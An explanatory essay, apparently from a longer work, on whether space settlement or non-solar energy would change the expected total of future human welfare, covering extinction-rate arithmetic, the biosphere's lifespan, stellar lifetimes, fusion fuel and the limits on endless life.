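# Would space colonisation or non-solar energy change the expected total of future human welfare?

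## What the question asks and how the total is calculated

The Sun is slowly getting brighter and will eventually make the Earth too hot to live on. The astronomer Gaudi, in the university lecture *Death on Earth and Death in the Universe*, puts the first serious danger about a billion years away. According to NASA's *Living in a Dying Solar System, Part 2* (2009), the Sun will swell into a red giant in roughly 5 billion years. People who could live only on Earth, and only by sunlight, would have to die out by some point between those two dates.

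They might escape that end in two ways. One is space colonisation, which means founding communities beyond Earth that could survive without its help. The other is non-solar energy, which does not come from sunlight and includes nuclear fission, nuclear fusion and the heat inside a planet. The question is whether either possibility changes the expected total of future human welfare.

Welfare is how well people's lives go for them. To calculate its expected total, we multiply the total welfare in each possible future by the probability of that future, then add up the results. A future with a 1 per cent chance of happening and 500 trillion good years of life in it adds 5 trillion good years to the expected total. The question is whether the expected total changes when we include the chance of people living beyond Earth or without the Sun's energy, which is separate from whether anyone should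 spend money on space travel.

Sittler (2018), in *The expected value of the long-term future*, writes the total as a sum over time of three factors:

V = Σ P(t) × N(t) × Q(t)

P(t) is the probability that humanity survives to period t, N(t) is the number of people alive then if it does, and Q(t) is their average welfare during that period. If humanity has a 60 per cent chance of surviving to the fiftieth century from now, and 10 billion people would then be alive, each with one unit of welfare, that century adds 6 billion units to the expected total. The total is the sum of these amounts over all future centuries.

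Other writers add up the same kind of thing in slightly different ways. The economist Ng (1991), in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, combines the number of people and their average welfare into one quantity, multiplies it by the probability of survival and integrates from now to infinity. The philosopher Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, draws a curve of humanity's value at each moment and takes the area under it. His curve describes a single future with a definite end, so probability comes in only when one compares several curves.

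### Where settlement or new energy could enter

Space colonisation or non-solar energy could most obviously change the total through the time limit, T, the date after which people could not live even if no catastrophe had struck. Ord distinguishes an end with an external cause, such as the Sun burning out, from one caused by human activity, such as developing a dangerous technology. Moving to a younger star postpones an external end but may do nothing about one that humans cause.

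More people could also be alive at once. The carrying capacity of a place is the number of people that it and its energy supply can support at one time. Settling a second world adds its carrying capacity to Earth's, and a new energy source can raise Earth's own. Ćirković's *Forecast for the Next Eon* counts moments of conscious experience instead of welfare, and assumes that the maximum number of observers is proportional to the energy a civilisation uses. On that assumption, fusion power could increase the total long before the Sun became a problem.

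Settlement might also lower the extinction rate, r (the yearly probability that humanity dies out, given that it has survived until then), because a disaster on one world might spare the others. Gottlieb (2022) calls large-scale, self-sufficient settlement a plausible means of reducing existential risk (the risk of extinction or of some comparably permanent ruin).

The last entry point is Q(t), the quality of the lives. New worlds could be better or worse places to live than Earth. Q(t) is the only one of the four that can change the sign of the whole sum. Sittler points out that if average welfare were negative, longer survival and larger populations would generally do harm.

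Settlement could well change several of these at once, in which case the order of averaging and multiplying matters. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, 10 billion people stay on Earth and have a 10 per cent chance of lasting to some distant date. In the other, a trillion people live on many worlds and have a 90 per cent chance. Averaging the survival chances (50 per cent) and the populations (505 billion) separately, then multiplying the two averages, gives about 253 billion expected people at that date. Multiplying survival by population within each future, then averaging the results, gives about 451 billion. Sittler treats survival and population as roughly independent to keep the model workable, but names settlement as the clear exception, because large populations would then go together with low risk.

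### Life expectancy with and without a time limit

The extinction rate and the time limit together fix how long humanity can expect to last, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose that r stays the same for ever. Each year the chance of still being here shrinks by the same proportion, so the chance of lasting at least t years is

P(t) = e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. Ng finds the life expectancy by averaging over the possible dates of extinction. For the end to fall in a short interval dt just after date t, humanity has to survive until t and then die out, which has probability r e^(−rt) dt. The average date is

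∫ t × r e^(−rt) dt, from 0 to infinity, = 1/r

If the risk of extinction is constant at 1 in 1,000 a year, humanity's expected survival time is 1,000 years. Its "half-life", the time it has an even chance of surviving, is shorter. The chance of surviving t years is e^(−rt), where r is the annual risk, and this falls to one half when t = 0.693/r, or 693 years here. The average is higher because humanity has a small chance of surviving much longer.

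The same answer comes from the area under the survival curve. A year that humanity has a 90 per cent chance of living through contributes nine-tenths of a year to its life expectancy, a year with a 5 per cent chance contributes a twentieth, and the sum of all these contributions, the integral of e^(−rt), is again 1/r. This way of doing it makes the time limit easy to handle, because a limit simply cuts the curve off at T:

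∫ e^(−rt) dt, from 0 to T, = (1 − e^(−rT))/r

Medical statisticians know this quantity well. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend it for clinical trials, where it is the life expectancy of patients up to a chosen date. Their formula for a constant death rate is the one above in different notation. The method also works when the rate rises or falls. Piller, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *Reduction techniques for survival analysis*, give the general rule that the survival probability is e raised to minus the sum of the rate over time. Life expectancy is still the area under the survival curve. Ng prefers a constant rate for humanity, arguing that we know too little to justify any other shape.

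If the population and its average welfare also stay constant, the expected total is the number of people times their average welfare times this life expectancy. Multiplying any one of these by some factor multiplies the total by the same factor.

### What a later time limit is worth

The next calculation raises T from 1 billion years, roughly the Earth's limit, to 100 trillion years, about when Gaudi estimates the era of stars will end. The other quantities stay fixed.

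| Extinction rate per year | Chance of surviving 1 billion years | Life expectancy, T = 1 billion years | Life expectancy, T = 100 trillion years | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | practically zero | 10,000 years | 10,000 years | none |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0045% | 100 million years | 100 million years | up by 0.0045% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 37% | 632 million years | 1 billion years | 1.6 times |
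| 1 in 1 trillion | 99.9% | just under 1 billion years | 1 trillion years | about 1,000 times |

The limit increases by a factor of 100,000 in every row, but the effect on the expected total ranges from effectively nothing to a thousandfold gain. In the top row, the chance that humanity survives until the Earth becomes uninhabitable is e^(−100,000), a decimal with more than 43,000 zeros after the point, so postponing that date adds effectively nothing to the total.

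If the extinction rate is constant, humanity's life expectancy on reaching the old limit is the same as it was at the start, 1/r years. Removing the limit therefore adds 1/r years multiplied by the chance of reaching it, e^(−rT). At a rate of 1 in a billion, that is 37 per cent of a billion years, or 368 million years, which is exactly the gap between the two figures in that row. A later limit matters only if humanity has a reasonable chance of reaching the old one. If that chance is one in three, removing the limit raises the total by half. The gain shrinks very quickly once life expectancy is much shorter than T, and it is almost zero in the second row, where life expectancy is a tenth of T.

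Even in the bottom row, with an extinction rate of 1 in a trillion, humanity can expect to die out long before the stars do, so it does not get the whole 100 trillion years. The total would rise a hundred-thousandfold, in full proportion to the limit, only if the extinction rate were even closer to zero.

With 8 billion people, one unit of welfare per person per year, and the 1-in-10,000 annual extinction rate from the top row, the expected total is 8 billion × 10,000, or 80 trillion units. A later T leaves it at 80 trillion, but halving the extinction rate or doubling the population doubles it. Somebody who is sure that humanity will be gone in a few tens of thousands of years can therefore still think that settlement matters a good deal, provided that it comes soon. If the extra 8 billion people arrive only after 20,000 years, the increase drops from 100 per cent to 14 per cent, because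 there is only a 14 per cent chance that anyone will be left to found the new communities.

If total welfare grew by a fixed percentage each year, and that percentage were higher than the extinction rate, Ng's integral would be infinite. But he shows that such growth cannot last. At 1 per cent a year, the population would multiply by more than 10^86 in 20,000 years, and the bodies alone would need more mass than exists within 20,000 light-years. Settlers who spread out in all directions at a steady speed reach a volume that grows with the cube of time. With a constant extinction rate r, the chance of surviving to time t is e^(−rt), which eventually falls faster than that volume grows. If there is also a limit on how good each life can be, the expected total is finite, however large.

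### Two assumptions and three views

Two assumptions about value lie behind this arithmetic, and they stay in force until a rival explicitly replaces them.

The first is the total view, on which an outcome is better the more total welfare it contains, so extra happy lives add value. Ng holds this view, but many people do not. The main alternative is to count average welfare instead. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) covers both views with a parameter that runs from 0, where only average welfare at each date counts, to 1, where every additional person counts in full. At 0, a settlement that only adds people with ordinary lives adds no value, though a longer future still counts for more. In the paper's model, the parameter makes no difference if the population is constant.

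The other assumption is that welfare counts the same whenever it occurs. Economists often discount future benefits by a fixed percentage per year. Some of their reasons are good, such as that a pound is worth less to richer descendants, but those reasons apply to money. Ord works with welfare itself and, following what he describes as the consensus of moral philosophers, does not discount it for its date alone. Doing so at even 0.1 per cent a year would cut the weight of welfare 10,000 years away to less than a twenty-thousandth, so the far future would drop out of the total by assumption.

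Distant welfare still counts for less in the sum, because it may never come about. Ng (2002), in *Intertemporal Impartial Welfare Maximization*, discounts for this reason alone. People in the far future matter as much as we do, and their welfare is weighted by the probability that it will be realised. Growiec and Prettner find that, when population is constant and there is no other reason to discount, the discount rate equals the extinction rate. So r plays the same role as the discount rate in ordinary economics, and people who disagree about r also disagree about how much weight the far future gets.

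With these assumptions, people still reach three different answers. The first is that the gain from settlement or non-solar energy is negligible, because at a yearly risk anywhere near Ng's own guess of 0.01 per cent, extinction would come long before the Sun forced anybody to move. The second is that the gain is enormous, because even a modest chance of a vast and lasting civilisation outweighs everything that could happen on one planet. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* starts from the premise that nearly all the expected value or disvalue of a future with humanity lies in scenarios with space colonisation. The third is that the total could fall, because colonisation might produce suffering on an astronomical scale, as Althaus and Gloor warn in *Reducing risks of astronomical suffering*.

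## How long Earth, other stars and other energy sources could support people

Because the Sun is slowly brightening, people who stay on Earth and depend on sunlight will lose the plants that feed them, then probably the oxygen they breathe, and finally the oceans, all well before the Sun dies. As the Sun turns hydrogen into helium, its core contracts and grows denser, which speeds up fusion. Sunlight will be about 9 per cent stronger in a billion years and 20 per cent stronger in two billion.

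### Plants, oxygen and oceans

Earth has a slow thermostat that offsets some of this. Volcanoes release carbon dioxide, which dissolves in rain and reacts with silicate rock, a process called weathering. Rivers carry the products to the sea, where the carbon settles as carbonate rock. The seafloor eventually sinks into the mantle, and volcanoes release the carbon again. Weathering runs faster in a warmer climate, so it should remove more carbon dioxide from the air as the Sun brightens. This would weaken the greenhouse effect, but it would also leave less carbon dioxide for plants, which need it to grow.

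Lovelock and Whitfield calculated in 1982 that within 100 million years carbon dioxide would fall to 150 parts per million, which they took as the minimum for most plants. The air now holds more than 400. Caldeira and Kasting (1992), in *The life span of the biosphere revisited*, pointed out that maize, sugar cane and other plants that use C4 photosynthesis, which needs less carbon dioxide, can live on less than 10 parts per million. They therefore estimated that plant life would last another 0.9 billion years. If carbon dioxide stayed high enough, they expected heat to kill the plants in about 1.5 billion years.

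Most studies over the next thirty years also estimated about a billion years. Graham, Halevy and Abbot (2024), in *Substantial extension of the lifetime of the terrestrial biosphere*, revised the assumptions. Earlier models assumed that weathering speeds up about 2.7-fold for every 10 to 20 degrees of warming, but recent data suggest that this takes 30 to 40 degrees. Carbon dioxide would then fall more slowly. It might even recover for a while, because struggling plants put less acid into the soil and so weather less rock. Graham and colleagues also lowered the minimum carbon dioxide level for C4 plants to 2.9 parts per million and raised the heat limit from 50 °C to 65 °C. The evidence for 65 °C is a grass on geothermal ground that stays healthy through weeks of ten-hour days at that soil temperature, but only if its roots host a particular fungus that carries a particular virus. One grass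 is weak evidence for a limit on all future plants, though plants could evolve to tolerate more heat over a billion years.

Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, instead changed the climate model, running 29 simulations in three dimensions. This kind of model generally produces less warming for a given increase in sunlight than the simple models used in earlier work, which treat the Earth as a single point or a row of latitude bands. Many of those simple models derive from the same original, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The simulations covered two extreme cases, one where carbon dioxide stays at today's level and the planet heats up, and one where the temperature stays at today's level and carbon dioxide falls.

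| Estimate | What ends | Billions of years from now |
|---|---|---|
| Caldeira and Kasting | C4 plants | 0.9 by starvation, 1.5 by heat |
| Graham and colleagues | land plants | 1.6 with a 50 °C limit, 1.86 with 65 °C |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, carbon dioxide falls | plants | 1.35 with a limit of 10 parts per million, 1.84 with 1 |
| Haqq-Misra and Wolf, carbon dioxide stays | land plants | 1.68 with a 50 °C limit, 1.87 with 65 °C |

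The newer dates are upper estimates, and some depend on uncertain assumptions. The figure of 1.84 billion years assumes that cacti and water plants can survive on 1 part per million of carbon dioxide, which Haqq-Misra and Wolf suggest only tentatively. Graham and colleagues get 0.5 to 1.86 billion years across the full range of weathering behaviour that the data allow.

Zhu, Graham and Abbot (2025), in *Seafloor Weathering and Stochastic Outgassing Unlikely to Significantly Shorten the Future Lifespan*, tested how two factors left out of the longer estimate would affect it. If rock on the seafloor also weathers, and does so much faster in warmth, plants starve about 300 million years sooner. Variation in volcanic output could matter more. In simulations that combined it with strong seafloor weathering, plant life ended within 0.8 billion years in fewer than 1 per cent of runs with mild variation,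 and in 84 per cent of runs with variation ten times larger. The setting that best matches the geological record lies between these, and plant life ended early in a sizeable share of its runs. That setting may exaggerate the danger, because it also makes volcanoes almost stop from time to time. Plant life seems likely to last more than 1 billion years, but I don't think the older estimate has been refuted.

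Oxygen depends on plants and other photosynthetic life, so it should decline as they do. Ozaki and Reinhard (2021), in *The future life span of Earth's oxygenated atmosphere*, ran a model of the Earth's chemistry about 400,000 times, starting 600 million years ago, and continued the 4,787 runs that ended up resembling the present. On average, oxygen fell below a tenth of today's level 1.05 billion years from now and below a hundredth after 1.08 billion, with an uncertainty of about 0.15 billion years on each. People could not breathe at either level. However, the collapse comes mainly from falling carbon dioxide, and the model uses the older, stronger response of weathering to heat. If Graham and colleagues are right about weathering, oxygen should last longer too, but estimating how much longer would require rerunning the oxygen model.

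Earth starts to lose its oceans when the surface reaches roughly 75 °C, because water vapour then rises high enough for sunlight to split it, and the hydrogen escapes to space. Climate models differ on when the loss begins. The dates collected by Haqq-Misra and Wolf range from 1.1 to about 2.2 billion years from now, and at the earliest date the loss would begin before plants die out. A fall in atmospheric oxygen might slow the loss. According to *The Oxygen Valve on Hydrogen Escape Since the Great Oxidation Event* (2025), less oxygen means less ozone, which may leave the air colder at the height where water vapour enters the upper atmosphere, so less vapour gets through.

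Rising temperatures would endanger people sooner than the hardiest plants. With carbon dioxide at today's level, Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations give an average surface temperature of 28 °C in a billion years and 36 °C in 1.5 billion, compared with 15 °C now. People with plenty of energy could move indoors, grow food under lamps and make oxygen from water, so they could survive the end of wild plants. If they rely on the open air, one billion years is still a reasonable round figure for T. Increasing T to 1.87 billion years raises the expected total by a third if the extinction rate is 1 in a billion a year.

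### Other stars and the end of matter

The Sun will become a red giant when the hydrogen in its core runs out, about 5 billion years from now. Smaller stars last far longer. Adams and Laughlin (1996), in *A Dying Universe*, give the rough rule

lifetime ≈ 10 billion years × M^(−α), with α between 3 and 4

where M is the star's mass in units of the Sun's. A star a tenth as heavy as the Sun therefore lasts at least 10 trillion years. Heavier stars have more fuel but burn it much faster. Very small stars have another advantage, which is that their gas circulates all the way through, so they can burn nearly all their hydrogen, while the Sun can use only what is in and around its core. The smallest star that can burn hydrogen at all begins with about a ten-thousandth of the Sun's brightness. It takes some 11 trillion years to become 90 per cent helium.

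Galaxies also run out of gas for new stars, after roughly 1 to 10 trillion years by the same calculation. After that, a few more stars form when brown dwarfs (bodies too light to burn hydrogen) collide. Gaudi's figure of 100 trillion years for the end of the star era includes the time the longest-lived stars take to burn out. Most stars are red dwarfs, which are small and dim but brighten as they age, so a galaxy's total light dims little until late in the star era. A trillion years from now, the Milky Way should still shine about as brightly as 10 billion Suns.

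The accelerating expansion of the universe limits how many of these stars anyone could use. Within about 100 billion years, only the Milky Way and its close neighbours, known as the Local Group, will still be within reach. *Life Versus Dark Energy* (2018) considers a civilisation that builds collectors around distant stars and uses the stars' own light to push them home. If the stars can travel at up to a tenth of the speed of light, and nearly all the collected energy goes into moving them, the Local Group would have several thousand times more starlight in 30 billion years than it otherwise would. Nobody knows how to do this, and the calculation shows only that physics permits it.

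After the stars burn out, planetary systems and galaxies would slowly break up. Dyson (1979), in *Time Without End*, estimated that passing stars would strip planets from their suns in about 10^15 years, and that most stars would escape from their galaxies in about 10^19 years. Some theories of particle physics predict that protons, which are in every atom, eventually decay, in which case planets and dead stars would turn into radiation. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), a paper on how a civilisation might wait for the universe to cool, gives 10^34 years as the earliest that this could happen. Black holes would then be the last large objects left, and they too would evaporate, over roughly 10^60 to 10^100 years.

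### Fuel that does not come from the Sun

World energy use is about 20 terawatts, or 6.3 × 10^20 joules a year. A tonne of uranium or thorium yields about 8 × 10^16 joules if it fissions completely, so 8,000 tonnes a year would supply all of this. A tonne of deuterium, the heavy form of hydrogen, yields about four times as much if it fuses completely, and each tonne of seawater contains 33 grams of it. The table shows how many years the fuel would last at the current rate of energy use.

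| Fuel | Amount | Years of supply at 20 terawatts |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium in known deposits, ordinary reactors | 8 million tonnes | 6 |
| Uranium in known deposits, breeder reactors | 8 million tonnes | 1,000 |
| Thorium in known deposits, breeder reactors | 6.4 million tonnes | 800 |
| Uranium dissolved in seawater, breeder reactors | 4.5 billion tonnes | 570,000 |
| Deuterium in seawater, fusion | 46 trillion tonnes | 25 billion |

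Ordinary reactors release less than 1 per cent of the energy in mined uranium. Breeder reactors turn the rest of the uranium into fuel, so they get over a hundred times as much energy from the same ore. They can also turn thorium into fuel. Reactors now use about 65,000 tonnes of uranium a year to supply a small share of the world's energy. At that rate, the known deposits would last ordinary reactors roughly 120 years, and miners would find more if the price rose. About 47 terawatts of heat also flows out of the Earth's interior, but most of it is too spread out to use.

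The last row matters most for the far future, because 25 billion years is five times as long as the Sun has left. Deuterium is also stable, while half of any store of uranium decays in 4.5 billion years and half of any store of thorium in 14 billion. However, the first fusion plants would burn deuterium with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that they would have to make from lithium, which is much scarcer than deuterium. Fusing deuterium alone is harder. Growth would also shorten the supply. If energy use rose by 1 per cent a year, the same 25-billion-year supply would be gone in about 1,900 years.

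Since December 2022, the National Ignition Facility in California has repeatedly got more energy from fusion fuel than its lasers delivered, though much less than the lasers drew from the grid. No fusion plant yet supplies electricity to customers.

Fusion turns only 0.7 per cent of its fuel's mass into energy, so a more efficient process, if one is available, would be a better use of matter. Stars convert an even smaller share of their total mass because they do not burn everything they contain. Newberry (2021), in *How many lives does the future hold?*, takes from Ord the estimate that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. For a star like the Sun, *That is not dead which can eternal lie* gets 0.07 per cent by multiplying the Sun's present output by 10 billion years. *On the stellar luminosity of the universe* gets about 0.35 per cent because it assumes that half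 of a star's mass goes through fusion. The estimates differ over how much of a star burns, and the smallest red dwarfs, which burn nearly all their hydrogen, should convert close to 0.5 per cent. On any of these figures, more than 99 per cent of a star's mass is never turned into energy.

Black holes could release much more of it. Gas spiralling towards a black hole is heated by friction and shines, giving off between 6 and about 40 per cent of its mass as energy before it falls in. The higher figure requires a black hole that spins very fast. Very small black holes might release even more, because according to Hawking's theory black holes give off radiation and shrink, and the smallest do so fastest. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (2014) describes feeding matter into microscopic black holes and running heat engines on the radiation, which could in principle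 convert almost all the mass to energy. The paper describes its figures for speed and efficiency as pure guesses. If the method worked, a dead star would yield a few hundred to more than a thousand times the energy it had given out in its life.

### Why more fuel does not keep the Earth cool

Even if a civilisation had 25 billion years of fuel, the brightening Sun could make the Earth too hot for people to live in the open just as soon, because power stations do not reduce the sunlight the planet absorbs. The Earth now absorbs about 120,000 terawatts (some 170,000 arrive, and the planet reflects about 30 per cent). In a billion years it will absorb roughly 11,000 terawatts more, which is 550 times the rate at which people now use energy. Refrigeration cannot remove this heat from the planet, because a refrigerator only moves heat from one place to another and adds some of its own. Sealed,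 cooled towns powered by reactors might survive on a hot planet, but they would support far fewer people than the open Earth does.

Non-solar power also warms the planet directly, since almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat. Today's 20 terawatts are less than 0.02 per cent of absorbed sunlight, which is too little to matter for the global climate. But 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight is 1,200 terawatts, or 60 times present use, and growth of 1 per cent a year multiplies use by 60 in

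ln 60 / ln 1.01 ≈ 411 years.

In Haqq-Misra and Wolf's simulations, with carbon dioxide at today's level, 4.4 per cent more sunlight warms the surface by about 8 degrees. As a rough estimate, waste heat equal to 1 per cent of absorbed sunlight should therefore warm it by nearly 2 degrees. Another 150 years of the same growth would bring the warming to 8 degrees. After about 710 years of growth in all, waste heat would equal 20 per cent of absorbed sunlight, as much as the Sun will add in the next 2 billion years. In the simulations, that much extra heat raises the average surface temperature to 75 °C.

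Waste heat limits how far fusion could raise the Earth's carrying capacity. If each person used as much energy as the average person does now, 1,200 terawatts would support about 500 billion people, and their waste heat alone would make the planet about 2 degrees warmer. Solar power adds little heat when it uses sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway, and energy use on Earth may well stop growing long before waste heat becomes a serious problem.

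### Shading the Earth or moving it

To stay habitable as the Sun brightens, the Earth has to absorb less sunlight. Haqq-Misra and Wolf mention three ways to do this, the most modest of which is to put sunshades in space or reflecting particles in the upper air. Cancelling the next billion years of brightening would mean blocking about 8 per cent of sunlight. In space, this would take a shade or a swarm of shades covering at least 10 million square kilometres, about the area of Canada. Shading would protect plants from the heat and also keep warming from speeding up the loss of carbon dioxide from the air. Each further 1 per cent of sunlight blocked would allow people to release another 1,200 terawatts of waste heat.

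Alternatively, people could move the Earth outwards. Sunlight weakens with the square of distance, so if the Sun became 20 per cent brighter, the Earth would need an orbit √1.2 = 1.095 times as wide, about 14 million kilometres further out, to receive the same sunlight as before. Moving the planet that far against the Sun's gravity would take 2.3 × 10^32 joules. The Sun radiates that much energy in a week, but all the deuterium in the oceans would supply only about a fourteenth of it. Spread over 2 billion years, the move would require about 3,700 terawatts, which is 180 times present energy use. Some proposals would take the energy from Jupiter's orbit by repeatedly steering a large asteroid past Jupiter and Earth. A mistake with the asteroid could end civilisation.

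The most ambitious method is to remove mass from the Sun so that it would burn more slowly. By Adams and Laughlin's rule, a star with 80% of the Sun's mass lasts 1.9 to 2.4 times as long as the Sun.

Sunshades could keep the Earth cool without space settlements or new energy sources, which weakens the case for both. If they worked, the time limit for people on Earth would be closer to 5 billion years than 1 billion, so settling other worlds would add less. People able to found a self-sufficient town on another world could probably also build a sunshade, though it would need maintenance for longer than animals have existed.

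### Living far from any star

Non-solar energy helps most when people live far from the Sun. A settlement of a million people who each use 10 kilowatts (four times today's world average) would need less than a tonne of deuterium a year as fusion fuel. If ice has the same share of deuterium as seawater, a cubic kilometre contains about 30,000 tonnes, enough for more than 30,000 years. Comets and frozen moons could therefore supply such a settlement with energy in place of sunlight. Its waste heat would also be easy to get rid of, because a settlement in open space can build more surface to radiate from and has no nearby star heating it.

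That frees settlers from having to find an Earth-like planet around a suitable star, and they could start while the Sun is still young. They could also survive after the last star goes out, because white dwarfs and planets would still hold most of their mass. People could do more with that mass by waiting to use it, because the universe keeps cooling and a given amount of energy does more work in colder surroundings. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* calculates that a unit of energy could eventually power up to 10^30 times as much computation as it does now. This would matter a great deal to digital people, meaning possible future minds that run on computers and have welfare of their own, but it would not help human bodies, which have to stay at 37 °C.

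### Whether life could go on for ever

Dyson, a physicist, argued in 1979 that life could have endless experience on a finite amount of energy. He assumed that a mind is a matter of structure, so that one could copy it into another material, and that a copy running at half the temperature would think the same thoughts at half the speed. A creature's experience per second is then proportional to its temperature. Its energy use per second is proportional to the square of its temperature, because a cooler creature thinks more slowly and also uses less energy for each step of thought.

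Cooling down steadily is not enough, however. A creature has to get rid of its waste heat, and the most it can radiate falls as T³, faster than the T² at which it produces heat. Below a certain temperature it can no longer keep up. Dyson's answer was hibernation. The creature wakes for a fraction g of the time and radiates away its heat while it sleeps. If both g and T shrink in proportion to t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe, then

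total experience ∝ ∫ g T dt ∝ t^(1/4), which grows without limit

total energy ∝ ∫ g T² dt = ∫ t^(−9/8) dt, which is finite.

Dyson estimated that a society as complex as the whole human species could survive forever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours. The deuterium in the Earth's oceans would supply that much.

Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is accelerating, which undermines the scheme. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, point out that if the acceleration comes from a constant energy of empty space, the universe has a lowest temperature, about 3 × 10^−30 degrees above absolute zero. Nothing can stay colder than this without a refrigerator, which uses energy. The energy needed per thought therefore stops falling, and a finite store of energy can power only a finite number of thoughts.

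If the acceleration turned out to be temporary, that objection would no longer apply, but Krauss and Starkman have others that do not depend on acceleration. Anyone who hibernates needs an alarm clock, which uses energy and will eventually break, though perhaps after an extremely long time, with nobody awake to repair it. Nobody can collect unlimited energy in an expanding universe, because matter thins out faster than collecting machines can extend their reach. Computers that run very slowly can in theory use almost no energy per step, but a finite machine eventually fills its memory. It then has to erase something, which uses energy, or repeat old thoughts.

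I find the last point the hardest to answer. It depends on consciousness being a physical process in a finite system. Dyson assumed roughly the same, at least about structure. He foresaw the memory problem and proposed storing information in quantities such as the angle between two stars, measured ever more precisely as the universe expands. But in an accelerating universe, those stars eventually drift out of sight.

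The physical limit is still far off. Krauss and Starkman estimate that the available energy could sustain life with a metabolism like ours for more than 10^50 years, so proton decay may well set an earlier limit. They leave open the possibility that people might one day create new universes and move into them, which could allow an endless future and an infinite total of welfare. They describe this as far more speculative than anything else in their paper.

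## The view that the gain is negligible because extinction would come first

Other stars and fusion fuel could supply people with energy for trillions of years, but they would add to total welfare only if people survived to use them. People who think the expected gain is negligible are practically certain that nobody will. They argue that even a small yearly risk of extinction accumulates over a billion years, so war, disease or some future invention would very probably end humanity long before the Sun could.

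### Ng's three survival curves

Ng worked out the basic argument in 1991, while asking how cautious humanity should be about things that might destroy it, such as nuclear power and genetic engineering. The answer depends on how much future there is to lose, so he compared three possible shapes for humanity's survival curve:

- The chance of survival shrinks by the same proportion every year, because the extinction rate never changes.
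- The chance drops steeply for the next thousand years or so and then almost levels off, because humanity is especially vulnerable now but will be fairly safe if it gets through. Later writers call this idea the time of perils.
- The chance stays close to certainty until the Sun runs out, then falls almost to zero.

If humanity is safe from extinction until the Sun runs out, its life expectancy is almost equal to the time limit T, so doubling T nearly doubles the expected total. Doubling T has much the same effect if the danger passes within a thousand years, because nearly all the expected welfare then lies in the safe period that follows. But if the risk of extinction stays at or above 1 in 100 million a year, doubling T adds almost nothing.

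Ng chose the steady decline because he saw no strong reason for either alternative. Nuclear war threatens people now, but in a thousand years they may face something much more destructive, so nobody can be confident that the danger will fall. He also expected many other threats to arrive well before the Sun died. Even the Sun's death might not be fatal, since people might by then have replaced the Sun or moved to a planet with a younger one. He argued that a uniform rate is the more appropriate expectation when we know so little, and it makes the mathematics much easier.

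He put the annual risk of extinction at "perhaps about 0.01%". A risk of 1 per cent would mean a less than 37 per cent chance of surviving the next century, which he thought unreasonable. At 0.01 per cent, humanity has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 100,000 years, while the Earth should stay habitable for ten thousand times that long.

### Why growth does not rescue the distant future

The far future might be so much larger than the present that even tiny odds of reaching it would matter. Ng replies that population cannot keep growing by a fixed percentage, because even settlers travelling at the speed of light can reach only eight times as much matter each time their travel time doubles. Slower growth only delays the shortage. After about 208,000 years of growth at 0.001 per cent a year, a population grows more than eightfold each time the elapsed time doubles, so it must eventually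 need more matter than anyone can reach.

People might escape this limit by becoming happier instead of more numerous. Ng allows that genetic engineering could multiply each person's capacity for happiness by a million or even a trillion. But he argues that happiness needs a complex brain, and that a brain of a given size can be improved only so much. Beyond that point, more happiness requires a bigger brain and therefore more matter.

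Welfare can therefore grow no faster than t³ in the long run, while the chance of survival falls as e^(−rt). Multiplying the two and adding up over all time gives

∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt, from 0 to infinity, = 6/r⁴

which is finite for any rate above zero.

The formula also shows when the welfare would occur. At Ng's rate of 0.01 per cent, the product t³ e^(−rt) peaks after 30,000 years, and more than 99.9 per cent of the total falls within the first 150,000. Settlers spreading at the speed of light in every direction would greatly increase the expected total. On this view, settling other worlds could matter a great deal if it happened soon, because there would be more people, but outliving the Sun would add almost nothing.

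The proof only works if the extinction rate stays above some fixed level. If it fell towards zero quickly enough, the chance of survival would level off above zero, and only the limits on matter and energy would keep the total finite. Growiec and Prettner face a similar problem in a model where population grows by a constant proportion n each period. Their total is finite only if (1 − M)(1 + n) is less than 1, where M is the risk of extinction per period, and they note that a very low M may break this condition. Ng would answer that n cannot stay above zero for ever.

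### Counting in centuries

The philosopher David Thorstad reaches a similar conclusion with simpler mathematics. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a model of Ord's in which every century that humanity survives has the same value v, and the extinction rate r, here measured per century, never changes. The present century counts with probability 1 − r, the next with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Each term is 1 − r times the one before, so the series adds up to

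V = v(1 − r)/r

At an extinction risk of 20 per cent a century, close to some published estimates of the present danger, the whole future is worth 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as much as the present century. At 0.1 per cent, which Thorstad treats as optimistic, it is worth 999 times as much. If the series stops when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, it has about 10 million terms, one for each century. But more than 99.99 per cent of the sum comes from the first fifty terms at 20 per cent risk, and from the first 10,000 at 0.1 per cent.

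Thorstad then assumes that later centuries are worth more than earlier ones. With linear growth, the Nth century is worth N times as much as the present one, and V becomes v(1 − r)/r². With quadratic growth, it is worth N² times as much, and V becomes v(1 − r)(2 − r)/r³. He also considers cubic growth, to represent settlers expanding at a steady speed in all directions. The table gives the value of the future as a multiple of the present century's value.

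| How the value of a century grows | r = 20% per century | r = 0.1% per century |
|---|---|---|
| No growth | 4 | 999 |
| Linear | 20 | 999,000 |
| Quadratic | 180 | 2 billion |
| Cubic | 2,420 | 6 trillion |

Cutting the extinction rate from 20 to 0.1 per cent makes the future about 250 times as valuable without growth and 11 million times as valuable with quadratic growth. The more growth people expect, the more future value a high extinction rate removes. But even in the bottom right corner of the table, the average unit of welfare falls only about 400,000 years from now, far too early for the Sun to matter.

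Thorstad doubts that cubic growth will happen. Demographers expect the population to shrink, and a civilisation would have to put great effort into expansion for many centuries to send ships in every direction at once. It would also have to start soon. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent a century, the chance that anyone will be left to begin expanding is 11 per cent after ten centuries and about 1 in 70,000 after fifty.

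Settlement could also raise the total by lowering r. If it cut the rate by a fraction f in every century from now on, Thorstad's formula for the gain is

f/(1 − f) × v/r

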